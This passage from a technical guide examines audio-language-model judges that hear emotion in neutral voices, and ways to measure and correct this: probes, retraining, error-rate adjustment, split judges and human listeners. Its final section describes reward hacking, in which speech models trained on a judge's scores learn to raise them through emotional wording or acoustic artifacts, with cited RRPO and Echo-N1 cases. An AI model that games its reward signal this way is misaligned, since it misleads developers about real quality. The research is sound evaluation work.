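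To keep the words from giving away the emotion, a tester can have 20 people read 50 sentences in both a neutral and a joyful voice. A probe trained to tell the two voices apart should be tested on speakers and sentences that were not in its training set, and a second probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50 percent. If the real probe scores 90 percent in the middle of the encoder and 58 percent after the adapter, most of the relevant detail was lost before the language model could use it. If the score stays near 90 percent throughout and the judge still reports joy in neutral clips, the error more likely comes from the language model.

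Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Probing also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which companies don't provide for closed models such as Gemini and GPT-4o. For those, the tester has to change the input instead.

### What happened when researchers repaired a model

Another way to test the cause is to repair one part of the model and see whether accuracy improves. Pang and colleagues first took vectors from two intermediate encoder layers of Audio Flamingo 3 and gave them to its language model alongside the usual ones, without retraining the language model. Accuracy on VoxParadox rose only from 17.4 to 19.8 percent, or to 20.8 percent when they gave one of the new layers ten times the weight. Supplying the lost detail was not enough by itself, perhaps because the language model had never learned to use it.

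Their full repair changes both parts. A component that they call a Prompt-Conditioned Layer Mixer takes vectors from five encoder layers and combines them according to the question:

Z = Σ αₗ · Pₗ(Hₗ)

Here Hₗ is the output of encoder layer *l*, Pₗ is an adapter for that layer, and αₗ is the layer's weight. The weights add up to 1, and a small network calculates them from the text of the prompt. The network can therefore give an early layer more weight for a question about pitch than for a question about the topic of conversation.

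The researchers trained the mixer and the new adapters, then retrained the language model as well, using about 1.3 million examples. Finally, they used direct preference optimization on 20,000 pairs of answers to train it to favor the correct answer over a wrong one. None of the training data came from VoxParadox. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each stage and for versions without the mixer.

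| Version of Audio Flamingo 3 | All ten tasks | Emotion | Intonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 | 24.5 | 34.0 |
| Retrained, no mixer | 34.8 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Retrained with preference pairs, no mixer | 40.3 | 37.5 | 11.5 |
| Retrained with mixer | 60.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 |
| Retrained with mixer and preference pairs | 65.2 | 65.5 | 47.0 |

The share of answers that followed the words fell from 68.5 to 22.6 percent. Retraining without the mixer doubled the overall score, which suggests that the language model had not been using evidence it already received. Adding the mixer raised the score by another 25 points, so the loss of detail had also lowered the score.

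Part of the gain probably comes from practice on similar questions. The researchers built their training questions on pitch, volume, speed and vocal range the same way as the test questions, and the repaired model's pitch score rose from 11.0 to 85.5 percent. Its emotion and intonation scores improved less. The repair also worked on Qwen2-Audio, which reached 72.3 percent overall but only 27.5 percent on intonation, close to what guessing would get.

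Results on another benchmark, MMSU, suggest that the improvement isn't limited to this format. Audio Flamingo 3's score on the questions about voices rose from 37.7 to 54.8 percent, while its score on the whole benchmark hardly changed. Neither benchmark measures how often the repaired models report emotion in neutral voices.

Training only the adapter can make a model follow wrong transcripts more often. Billa trained parts of another open model, Ultravox, on recordings paired with wrong transcripts. Training the adapter alone increased the share of answers that followed the wrong transcript from 49.4 to 75.9 percent, while training the language model alone reduced it to 25.5 percent. This suggests that the language model is the main source of that error. But both kinds of training reduced accuracy on recordings without a transcript from 80 percent to about 55.

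### From perception to verdict

A judge may identify the emotion in a voice and still reach the wrong verdict. In August 2026, Miller and colleagues tested for this with the 189 sentences described earlier, each spoken in two emotions. They split the judge's task into three tests:

1. **Perception.** The judge hears the recording and chooses which of two emotions it expresses.
2. **Response choice.** The judge reads the transcript and the correct emotion, then chooses the more suitable of two replies. It receives no audio.
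3. **Final judgment.** The judge hears the recording and chooses between the two spoken replies, as it would in normal use.

Each test has a right and a wrong answer, so there are eight possible outcomes for every item.

| Perception | Response choice | Final judgment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Reliable judgment |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Has both skills but fails to combine them |
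| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Fails to detect the emotion |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Fails to connect the emotion with a reply |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Fails at every step |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct without detecting the emotion |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct without passing the response test |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correct by accident |

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers when the researchers prompted the judge to focus only on tone of voice. For the last column, they gave the judge its own answer from the perception test as text and asked it to choose a reply from the transcript. Guessing would give 50 percent in every column.

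| Judge | Perception | Response choice | Final judgment | Choice using its own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5 | 96.6 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 94.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5 | 95.5 | 59.0 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 96.6 | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 67.1 | 89.7 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7 | 96.0 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 92.6 | 53.8 | 56.1 |
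| Voxtral Small | 61.1 | 83.3 | 53.2 | 56.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 54.1 | 78.1 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3 | 80.7 | 47.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 57.4 | 84.7 | 47.1 | 52.6 |

Judges with similar final scores fail for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually identified the emotion and could nearly always match a reply to a given emotion, but its final judgments were only 10 points better than guessing. It did much better when it was given its own emotion label as text. GPT-4o was just as good at matching replies to emotions but often failed to identify the emotion, so giving it its own label helped little.

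The contrast is clearer after applying the correction for guessing introduced earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores 64 percent on perception and 20 percent on final judgment, and GPT-4o scores 18 percent and 8 percent.

Miller and colleagues report some of the eight outcomes as shares of all items. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the first two tests and failed the third on 26 percent of items, Gemini 3 Flash on 25 percent and Gemini 3 Pro on 19 percent. That 19 percent made up 26 percent of the items on which Gemini 3 Pro passed the first two tests, so it passed all three on about 54 percent of all items, compared with 37 percent for GPT-4o.

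Guessing also affects these shares. If a judge always chose the right reply from a written label but guessed in the other two tests, its results would be split evenly among four of the eight outcomes, so on 25 percent of items it would seem to have both skills but fail to combine them. The diagnosis is therefore convincing only for judges whose perception scores are well above 50 percent, as Gemini's are. Repeating each test with the options in a different order would help identify lucky guesses.

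The perception test may also be easier than the perception required for the final judgment, because the test names the two possible emotions. A judge choosing between replies has to recognize without this hint that the voice might be angry or sad, which could explain some of the gap between the two scores.

People took only the final test, and their median accuracy was 63 percent. The seven independent students scored between 54 and 72 percent, and one of the researchers scored 100 percent. Synthetic speech is unlikely to explain the pattern of failures, because the judges' results were very similar when Miller and colleagues used human recordings.

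The gap between people and models was much larger in longer conversations. The two conversations in each of 500 pairs had identical words, but the user's tone changed at different points, for example after the assistant failed to find a seafood restaurant or after it gave a vague answer about a hotel. The right reply addressed the cause of the change. People had a median accuracy of 90 percent, while no judge exceeded 54.5 percent.

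Gemini 3 Pro had trouble choosing the right reply as well as detecting emotion. When the prompt told it to look for the change in tone, it identified the emotion in 88.9 percent of the user's turns. It chose the right reply 51.6 percent of the time from the recordings, and only 70.3 percent of the time when it received every emotion in writing.

These tests measure wrong choices, but they can be adapted to study emotion reported in a neutral voice. Suppose a judge gives a neutral clip 4 out of 5 for warmth. The tester first asks the judge whether the voice sounds warm, then gives it the transcript and a written note that the voice is neutral, and asks for a score under the same rubric. A "yes" to the first question means the false report arises before the scoring. If the judge answers "no" and gives the written version a 1, it can hear that the voice is neutral and can apply the rubric, but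 fails to combine the two skills. If the written version also gets a 4, the rubric may be rewarding something else, such as kind words, in which case the high score isn't a report about the voice.

### Could the training data teach false reports?

It is expensive to pay people to listen to and describe the huge number of recordings needed to train an audio language model, so some training sets use descriptions written by a text model that can't hear the recordings. Developers give the text model a transcript and a list of measurements, such as "slightly high pitch, monotone, fast", and tell it to imagine that it can hear the clip and answer a question about the speaker. The audio model then learns to give that answer when it receives the recording.

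This method could teach a model to attribute the meaning of the words to the voice, because the text model has the full transcript but only a rough description of the sound. In one public set, a woman reads a passage about making butter and cheese in a voice labeled monotone, but the training answer says she may be a little enthusiastic, citing her pace and the clarity of the recording. Other answers in the same set correctly describe monotone readings as matter-of-fact, so the method doesn't always produce this error.

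The experiments in this section offer only indirect evidence that training data is a cause. Foo and colleagues compared audio language models with the text models they were built from. On average, the audio models answered more benchmark questions correctly without sound than the text models did (44.6 percent compared with 37.4 percent on MMAU, for example). Training with audio seems to have improved their ability to answer without it. They may have learned which answers usually go with which questions, but that differs from learning to describe a neutral voice as joyful.

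Training Audio Flamingo 3 on new data made it follow the words less, but this doesn't show that the original data caused the problem. Billa considers the large share of text in training a plausible cause of the preference for transcripts, but notes that the experiments can't separate its effects from those of the model's design.

None of these studies varied how the descriptions were written and then measured false reports about neutral voices, so the link remains an inference. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same recordings, one with listeners' descriptions and the other with descriptions a text model wrote from transcripts and measurements. If the second copy reported joy more often when neutral voices spoke joyful sentences, the descriptions would be the likely cause.

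## Correcting the judge or its scores

If a judge reports joy in flat voices, the options range from rewriting its prompt in an afternoon to spending months training a replacement. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with human listeners last because their cost recurs with every batch of recordings.

| Option | What it can fix | What to test on new control clips |
|---|---|---|
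| Change the prompt | Errors that the question or rubric causes | Hit and false-alarm rates, with neutral and emotional words |
| Restrict the judge | Reports about features it can't hear | Each remaining feature separately |
| Adjust the totals | Averages over many clips | Whether the error rates hold for the recordings in use |
| Split the task | The influence of words on the label for the voice | Each component alone, then all of them together |
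| Retrain | A model that loses or ignores acoustic detail | Speakers, sentences and synthesizers absent from the training data |
| Use human listeners | Single verdicts that matter | The listeners' own false-alarm rate |

The clips have to be new because picking the best of several repairs favors one that scored well by luck. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 100 neutral clips, and the judge's true false-alarm rate is 30 percent with all of them. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will show a rate of about 23 percent by chance. The tester should therefore set aside some control clips, with speakers and sentences that don't appear in the other clips, until the choice is final.

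### Changing the prompt

A new prompt is most likely to help when the old one caused the error, for example by leaving out a neutral option or naming the desired style. In Kuan and Lee's tests, models did better when the prompt explicitly allowed them to reject every listed answer, but telling models to ignore the spoken words did little in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. *GSRM* (2026), which describes a judge of synthetic speech, cites the prompting experiments in *AudioJudge* as evidence that most audio models struggle to judge reliably.

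Because a stricter prompt can lower the hit rate along with the false-alarm rate, the retest needs expressive clips as well as neutral ones.

### Keeping only the features that pass

A judge may be reliable about speaking rate but not about warmth, so each feature needs to be assessed separately. The Salesforce study by Sayyad and colleagues is a useful example to follow. Three trained raters and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 209 recordings from a customer-support voice agent on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. Of these, 152 were natural conversations and 57 were clips with deliberately added defects.

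The table shows how often Gemini's score was within one point of the raters' average. For comparison, the next column gives the same figure for a judge that always answers 5, calculated from the number of recordings with an average rating of 4 or higher. The last two columns give rank correlations.

| Quality | Gemini within 1 point | Always 5 within 1 point | Gemini and a rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
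| Accent handling | 92.3% | 97.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Speech clarity | 90.9% | 88.5% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Audio clarity | 89.0% | 87.1% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Natural prosody | 67.5% | 59.8% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Pronunciation of key details | 66.5% | 91.4% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sound during interruptions | 60.3% | 26.8% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Adapting speaking rate | 48.8% | 66.5% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Overall fidelity | 43.5% | 84.2% | −0.01 | 0.11 |

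On five qualities, including prosody, Gemini's correlation with human raters was within 0.07 of the raters' correlation with each other, and the researchers conclude that it could serve as a fourth rater for those qualities. This is a low standard, because the raters' correlations with each other were only 0.01 to 0.17. The researchers prefer the one-point measure where ratings bunch near the top of the scale, but on four of the eight qualities a judge that always answered 5 would have scored higher on it than Gemini.

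The prosody results don't show whether Gemini hears expression that isn't there. The top score requires natural pitch, rhythm, stress and emotional expressiveness all at once, so a single score can't show which of them Gemini misjudged, and there were no neutral control clips. The defect tests do hint at a problem. When the researchers distorted eight recordings by cutting off the peaks of the sound wave, Gemini lowered its prosody score by at least a point on four of them, while the raters' average never fell that far. But eight clips are too few to establish a pattern.

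Based on the results for each quality, the study's researchers recommend dropping overall fidelity and speaking rate from headline figures until someone rewrites their rubrics, and sending recordings with low audio-clarity scores to people. They also recommend repeating the check after changing models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share of prosody scores within one point of the human average rose to 92.3 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 67.0 percent, and the model scored prosody 0.55 points lower than people did on average.

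To apply this approach to hallucinated perception, a tester can measure a false-alarm rate for each reported feature. Suppose that on neutral voices with emotional words, the judge reports anger in 9 percent of clips and listeners report it in 10 percent, but the judge reports warmth in 54 percent and listeners in only 18 percent. The judge should then stop scoring warmth, but it can keep scoring anger if its hit rate for anger is also adequate. With a dozen features, one or two may pass by chance, so any feature that passes needs a second test on new clips.

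### Adjusting the totals

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can estimate how many voices were really expressive without changing the judge. Solving the earlier equation for the true share gives

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used for medical screening tests, corrects the share of calls in which a judge reports emotion, using the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose a judge with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 reports emotion in 41 percent of 1,000 calls. The estimated true share is (0.41 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30), or 20 percent.

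The adjustment corrects the average but leaves each verdict unchanged. The judge still flagged 410 calls, about 240 of them wrongly, and the formula can't show which ones.

The estimate is also less precise than one might expect from the number of calls. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend allows for uncertainty in the error rates too. If those rates come from 200 neutral and 200 expressive control clips, the interval runs from about 8 to 30 percent. Judging 10,000 calls instead of 1,000 would narrow it only from 22 percentage points to 19, because most of the uncertainty comes from the control clips.

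A more serious problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between the control clips and real use. The correction still works if the share of expressive voices changes, but the hit and false-alarm rates have to stay the same. In the earlier example, the judge had a hit rate of 72 percent and a false-alarm rate of 6 percent with neutral words, compared with 98 and 54 percent with emotional words. The next table applies the pooled rates to two phone lines on which 20 percent of voices are truly expressive.

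| Phone line | Reported share | Adjusted with pooled rates | Adjusted with rates for that wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, all emotional words | 62.8% | 60% | 20% |
| Bookings, all neutral words | 19.2% | −20% | 20% |

A negative share is an obvious warning, but a mistaken share of 60 percent could pass for a real result. Too few control examples can also produce negative shares. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the judge's false alarms from three examples, and as a result three of four adjusted figures for a film catalog fell below zero.

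Borrowing error rates from another speech system is risky for the same reason. In simulations by Fiedler, the difference between the hit and false-alarm rates was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for another. Using the first system's rates for both made the comparison less accurate than making no adjustment. To check for such differences, the tester can have a panel label a random sample of the real recordings, then compare the judge's error rates on that sample with its error rates on the control clips.

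### Splitting the task among several models

Another approach is to have one model label the voice and another decide how the label affects the score. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, built such a judge after preliminary tests in which audio language models hallucinated vocal cues based on the words. The judge scores, from 1 to 5, how well a voice assistant's spoken reply suits what the user said and how they said it. For example, "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" calls for different replies depending on whether the user sounds happy or angry.

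The judge works in four steps:

1. Whisper transcribes the user's remark and the reply.
2. Specialist classifiers label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender from the recording.
3. AudioReasoner, an audio language model with instructions to ignore the words, describes the tone of the reply.
4. A text model reads the transcripts, labels and description, and scores the reply by a written guideline.

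Three experts scored replies to 200 remarks in each of four categories: emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. The table gives each judge's correlation with the experts' scores.

| Judge | All four categories | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio, using the recordings directly | 0.618 | 0.612 | 0.541 |
| Split judge with true labels for the user's voice | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.779 |
| Split judge, classifiers trained on the same words in many styles | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.703 |
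| Split judge, classifiers trained without repeated words | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.669 |

The fair comparison is between 0.618 and 0.723, because nobody has true labels for new recordings. Yang and colleagues read gpt-audio's reasoning and found that the model often inferred a plausible situation from the words and neglected or invented vocal cues.

The last two rows of the table isolate a training method that the researchers call PolyTone. Suppose the training data contains "I just got a call from my boss" only in an angry voice. A classifier can then get that example right by associating the sentence with anger. If the data contains the same sentence equally often in angry, happy and sad voices, a classifier that uses only the words can be right just a third of the time, so it has to use the sound to do better.

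The method raised the correlation by 0.039 for emotion and 0.034 for sarcasm, but only 0.011 for gender and 0.004 for age, which are easier to recognize from a voice. These gains are modest. The classifiers may also do worse on other recordings, because the researchers generated the training and test speech in much the same way.

**The correlations do not measure false alarms.** The users' emotional remarks covered six emotions and no neutral category, so the test couldn't catch a judge that reports emotion in a neutral voice. The researchers also chose wording that suggested no particular emotion, which removed the main cue that could lead a judge to report emotion the voice doesn't contain. The experts rated how well the reply fit, not whether the judge had described a voice correctly.

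The results provide even less evidence about the voice of the reply. When the text model received true labels for the user but no description of how the reply sounded, the correlation was still 0.757. Adding the description raised it by only 0.019. The judge also scored the replies of three speech models 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than people did on the emotion category, although it had the true labels for the user.

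To reduce false alarms, a tester could extend PolyTone by adding a neutral reading of every training sentence, including those with joyful or angry wording. The tester would then retest the classifier on neutral readings of emotional sentences absent from its training data.

### Giving a text model measurements

*Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a split judge that requires no training. Software turns each spoken reply into a written record with a transcript, scores from an emotion classifier, estimates of accent and audio quality, and measurements of pitch, loudness and speaking rate. A text model reads the records of two replies and compares them on content, voice quality and delivery. On each criterion, it chooses one reply or answers "both good" or "both bad", and a fixed rule combines the three answers into an overall verdict.

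The researchers had an annotator label each of two existing benchmarks in the same way. They then compared TRACE with a judge that received the audio and a judge that received only transcripts. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the annotator's. The last row is calculated from the annotators' answers.

| Judge | SpeakBench, delivery | SpeakBench, overall | S2S-Arena, delivery | S2S-Arena, overall |
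|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 21.4 | 61.1 | 37.7 | 47.5 |
| Transcript only | 29.8 | 62.7 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| TRACE | 39.6 | 68.6 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
| Always "both bad" | 77.1 | 17.1 | 55.1 | 57.6 |

TRACE did better than the other two judges in every column, and on SpeakBench with GPT-4o it cost about $4, compared with $12.50 for the audio judge. But the annotators found the delivery of both replies unacceptable in most pairs, so a judge that always answered "both bad" would have agreed with them on delivery more often than TRACE did.

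TRACE's advantage seems to come partly from rejecting both replies more often. When the annotator of S2S-Arena had rejected both, the audio judge still picked a winner in 70.7 percent of pairs and TRACE in 48.6 percent. But as with a stricter prompt, fewer false reports came with more misses. When there was a real winner, TRACE identified it 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for the audio judge.

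### What if the label is wrong?

In both designs, the text model may copy a wrong label. Park and colleagues found that audio judges often copied wrong labels even when they had the recording. The text model in a split judge has no recording to check the label against. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that measurement errors can carry through to the verdict.

Splitting the task doesn't remove this risk, but it lets the tester locate and measure the error. Suppose a classifier labels 10 percent of neutral voices joyful when the words are joyful. For the other 90 percent it correctly answers "neutral", but the text model also has the transcript and reports joy in 20 percent of those anyway. If the text model always accepts a "joyful" label, the combined false-alarm rate is

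0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

In this case, replacing the classifier with a perfect one would lower the rate only to 20 percent. A safe design therefore needs several checks:

- **The classifier alone.** Its recording contains the words, so it too can be misled by them. The tester should measure its false-alarm rate on neutral voices with both neutral and emotional words.
- **A way to express doubt.** The classifier needs "neutral" and "uncertain" among its answers, and the text model should receive its scores for all the answers, not just the top label.
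- **The text model alone.** The tester changes the label while keeping the transcript fixed, then changes the transcript while keeping the label fixed. A score for the voice should follow the first change and ignore the second.
- **Conflicting evidence.** If the label is "excited" but pitch, loudness and pace are ordinary for that speaker, a person should hear the clip.

When the question is only how the voice sounds, the text model doesn't need the transcript. Leaving it out would remove the 20 percent error in the example. Chen and colleagues found that even models given the audio often named emotions less accurately when they were also given a neutral transcript.

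### Retraining the judge

Retraining makes sense when the tests show that the model loses acoustic detail or fails to use it. The strongest evidence for retraining comes from Pang and colleagues, who repaired Audio Flamingo 3, but they needed access to the model's weights and more than a million training examples.

Some newer judges are trained on examples chosen to make the sound matter. *EchoChat* (2026) describes a judge that is trained on replies with deliberately mismatched voices and scores content and vocal fit separately. *SDiaReward* (2026) describes another, trained on 11,000 pairs of spoken dialogues. It is meant to address the fact that general-purpose judges often can't tell natural speech from synthetic speech when the words are the same, which its developers call "modality blindness". Neither approach guarantees a low false-alarm rate on neutral voices, so that rate needs to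 be tested separately.

*GSRM* warns that a judge trained on another model's explanations can inherit that model's errors. Training on listeners' labels avoids this problem, but those labels reflect the listeners' own tendency to be influenced by words.

The retest should use speakers, sentences and synthesizers that are not in the training data, because a model may learn what "neutral" sounds like from one synthesizer instead of what neutral speech sounds like in general. It should also repeat the tests that the judge passed before, since training can damage other abilities.

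### Returning to human listeners

For estimating a single total, human listeners can be the better choice even on a limited budget. Suppose a company can pay for 400 labels and treats them as correct. If listeners label 400 randomly chosen calls and find 20 percent expressive, the margin of error is about 4 points. Using the same 400 labels on control clips for the judge in the earlier example gave a margin of about 11 points. The control clips are worthwhile when the company can reuse them for many batches of calls.

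Lee and colleagues work out when an adjusted judge is more precise than people. A judge that is equally accurate on positive and negative cases must be right more than about 85 percent of the time, and even then it is more precise only for some true shares of positive cases. None of the seven text judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met this condition, but one judge did on an easier benchmark.

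Listeners can also check the 410 calls that the judge flagged, which can remove most of the 240 false alarms. They would still miss the 30 expressive calls that the judge didn't flag, so they should also hear a random sample of the other 590. Sayyad and colleagues suggest that people check 10 percent of recordings on the qualities where the judge is reliable, and all of them on the two where it isn't. They estimate that having three people rate 100 five-minute conversations takes about 35 hours.

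Listeners also need control clips, mixed in without their knowledge, because emotional words can mislead them and their standards differ. In a separate evaluation for *ParaS2S*, ten people who had not been trained on the guideline tended to score replies higher than the experts had, possibly because they missed slight mismatches in tone.

### When the score trains a speech model

A judge's errors matter more when its scores are used as a reward in reinforcement learning. A speech model produces several replies, the judge scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn to raise its score without improving the voice, which is called reward hacking.

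A speech model could exploit the effect of wording on the judge in the earlier example. Switching from neutral to emotional words raises the judge's rate of reported emotion from 6 to 54 percent without any change in the voice. That is most of the increase the model would get by making the voice expressive instead. If learning to write "I'm so thrilled for you!" is easier than learning to sound thrilled, training may favor the wording.

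That is an expected risk, and none of the experiments described here has demonstrated it. Researchers have observed related forms of reward hacking:

- **In sound.** Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, trained a speech synthesizer with an emotion classifier as the reward, and found that it produced mouth clicks and harsh consonants that the classifier scored highly. Twenty listeners gave it 3.61 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.72 for a version trained only on recorded examples, although the margins of error overlap. Its emotion rating still rose from 3.52 to 3.65, so the reward also taught it something useful. With a classifier that was harder to fool, the ratings were 3.81 for naturalness and 3.78 for emotion.
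- **In text.** The developers of *Echo-N1* (2025) used a language model to reward text that sounded human. The reward kept rising while the trained model wrote increasingly strange text.

Neither case involved an audio language model rewarding emotional words. The synthesizer also had to read a fixed text, so unlike a voice assistant that writes its own replies, it couldn't have improved its score by changing the words.

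*ParaS2S* provides evidence that a judge's scores can also help. Yang and colleagues trained a faster model to imitate their split judge, then used it to reward the speech model Kimi-Audio. The judge gave the rewarded model an average score of 4.38, compared with 3.96 for a version trained only on example replies. The ten outside listeners also rated the rewarded model higher, at 4.30 compared with 4.00. But they rated each reply as a whole, and under the judge's guideline a reply with the right content in a plain voice scores 4 out of 5. Better wording could therefore account for much of the gain, and the published scores don't show how much the voice improved.

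Some developers use separate rewards for words and sound. The survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes ALPO, a method that applies one reward to a model's text and another to its speech. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for meaning also affects only the text. But separate rewards won't be enough if the judge behind the speech reward still bases its reports of emotion on the words.

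The developer can find out what training changed by having the speech model read the same sentences before and after training. If listeners hear no more warmth in the later recordings but the judge's scores for the model's own replies have risen, the voice has not improved, and the wording of the replies is a likely cause of the higher scores. The developer can also have a flat synthetic voice read the old and new replies. Any rise in the judge's warmth score must then come from the words.
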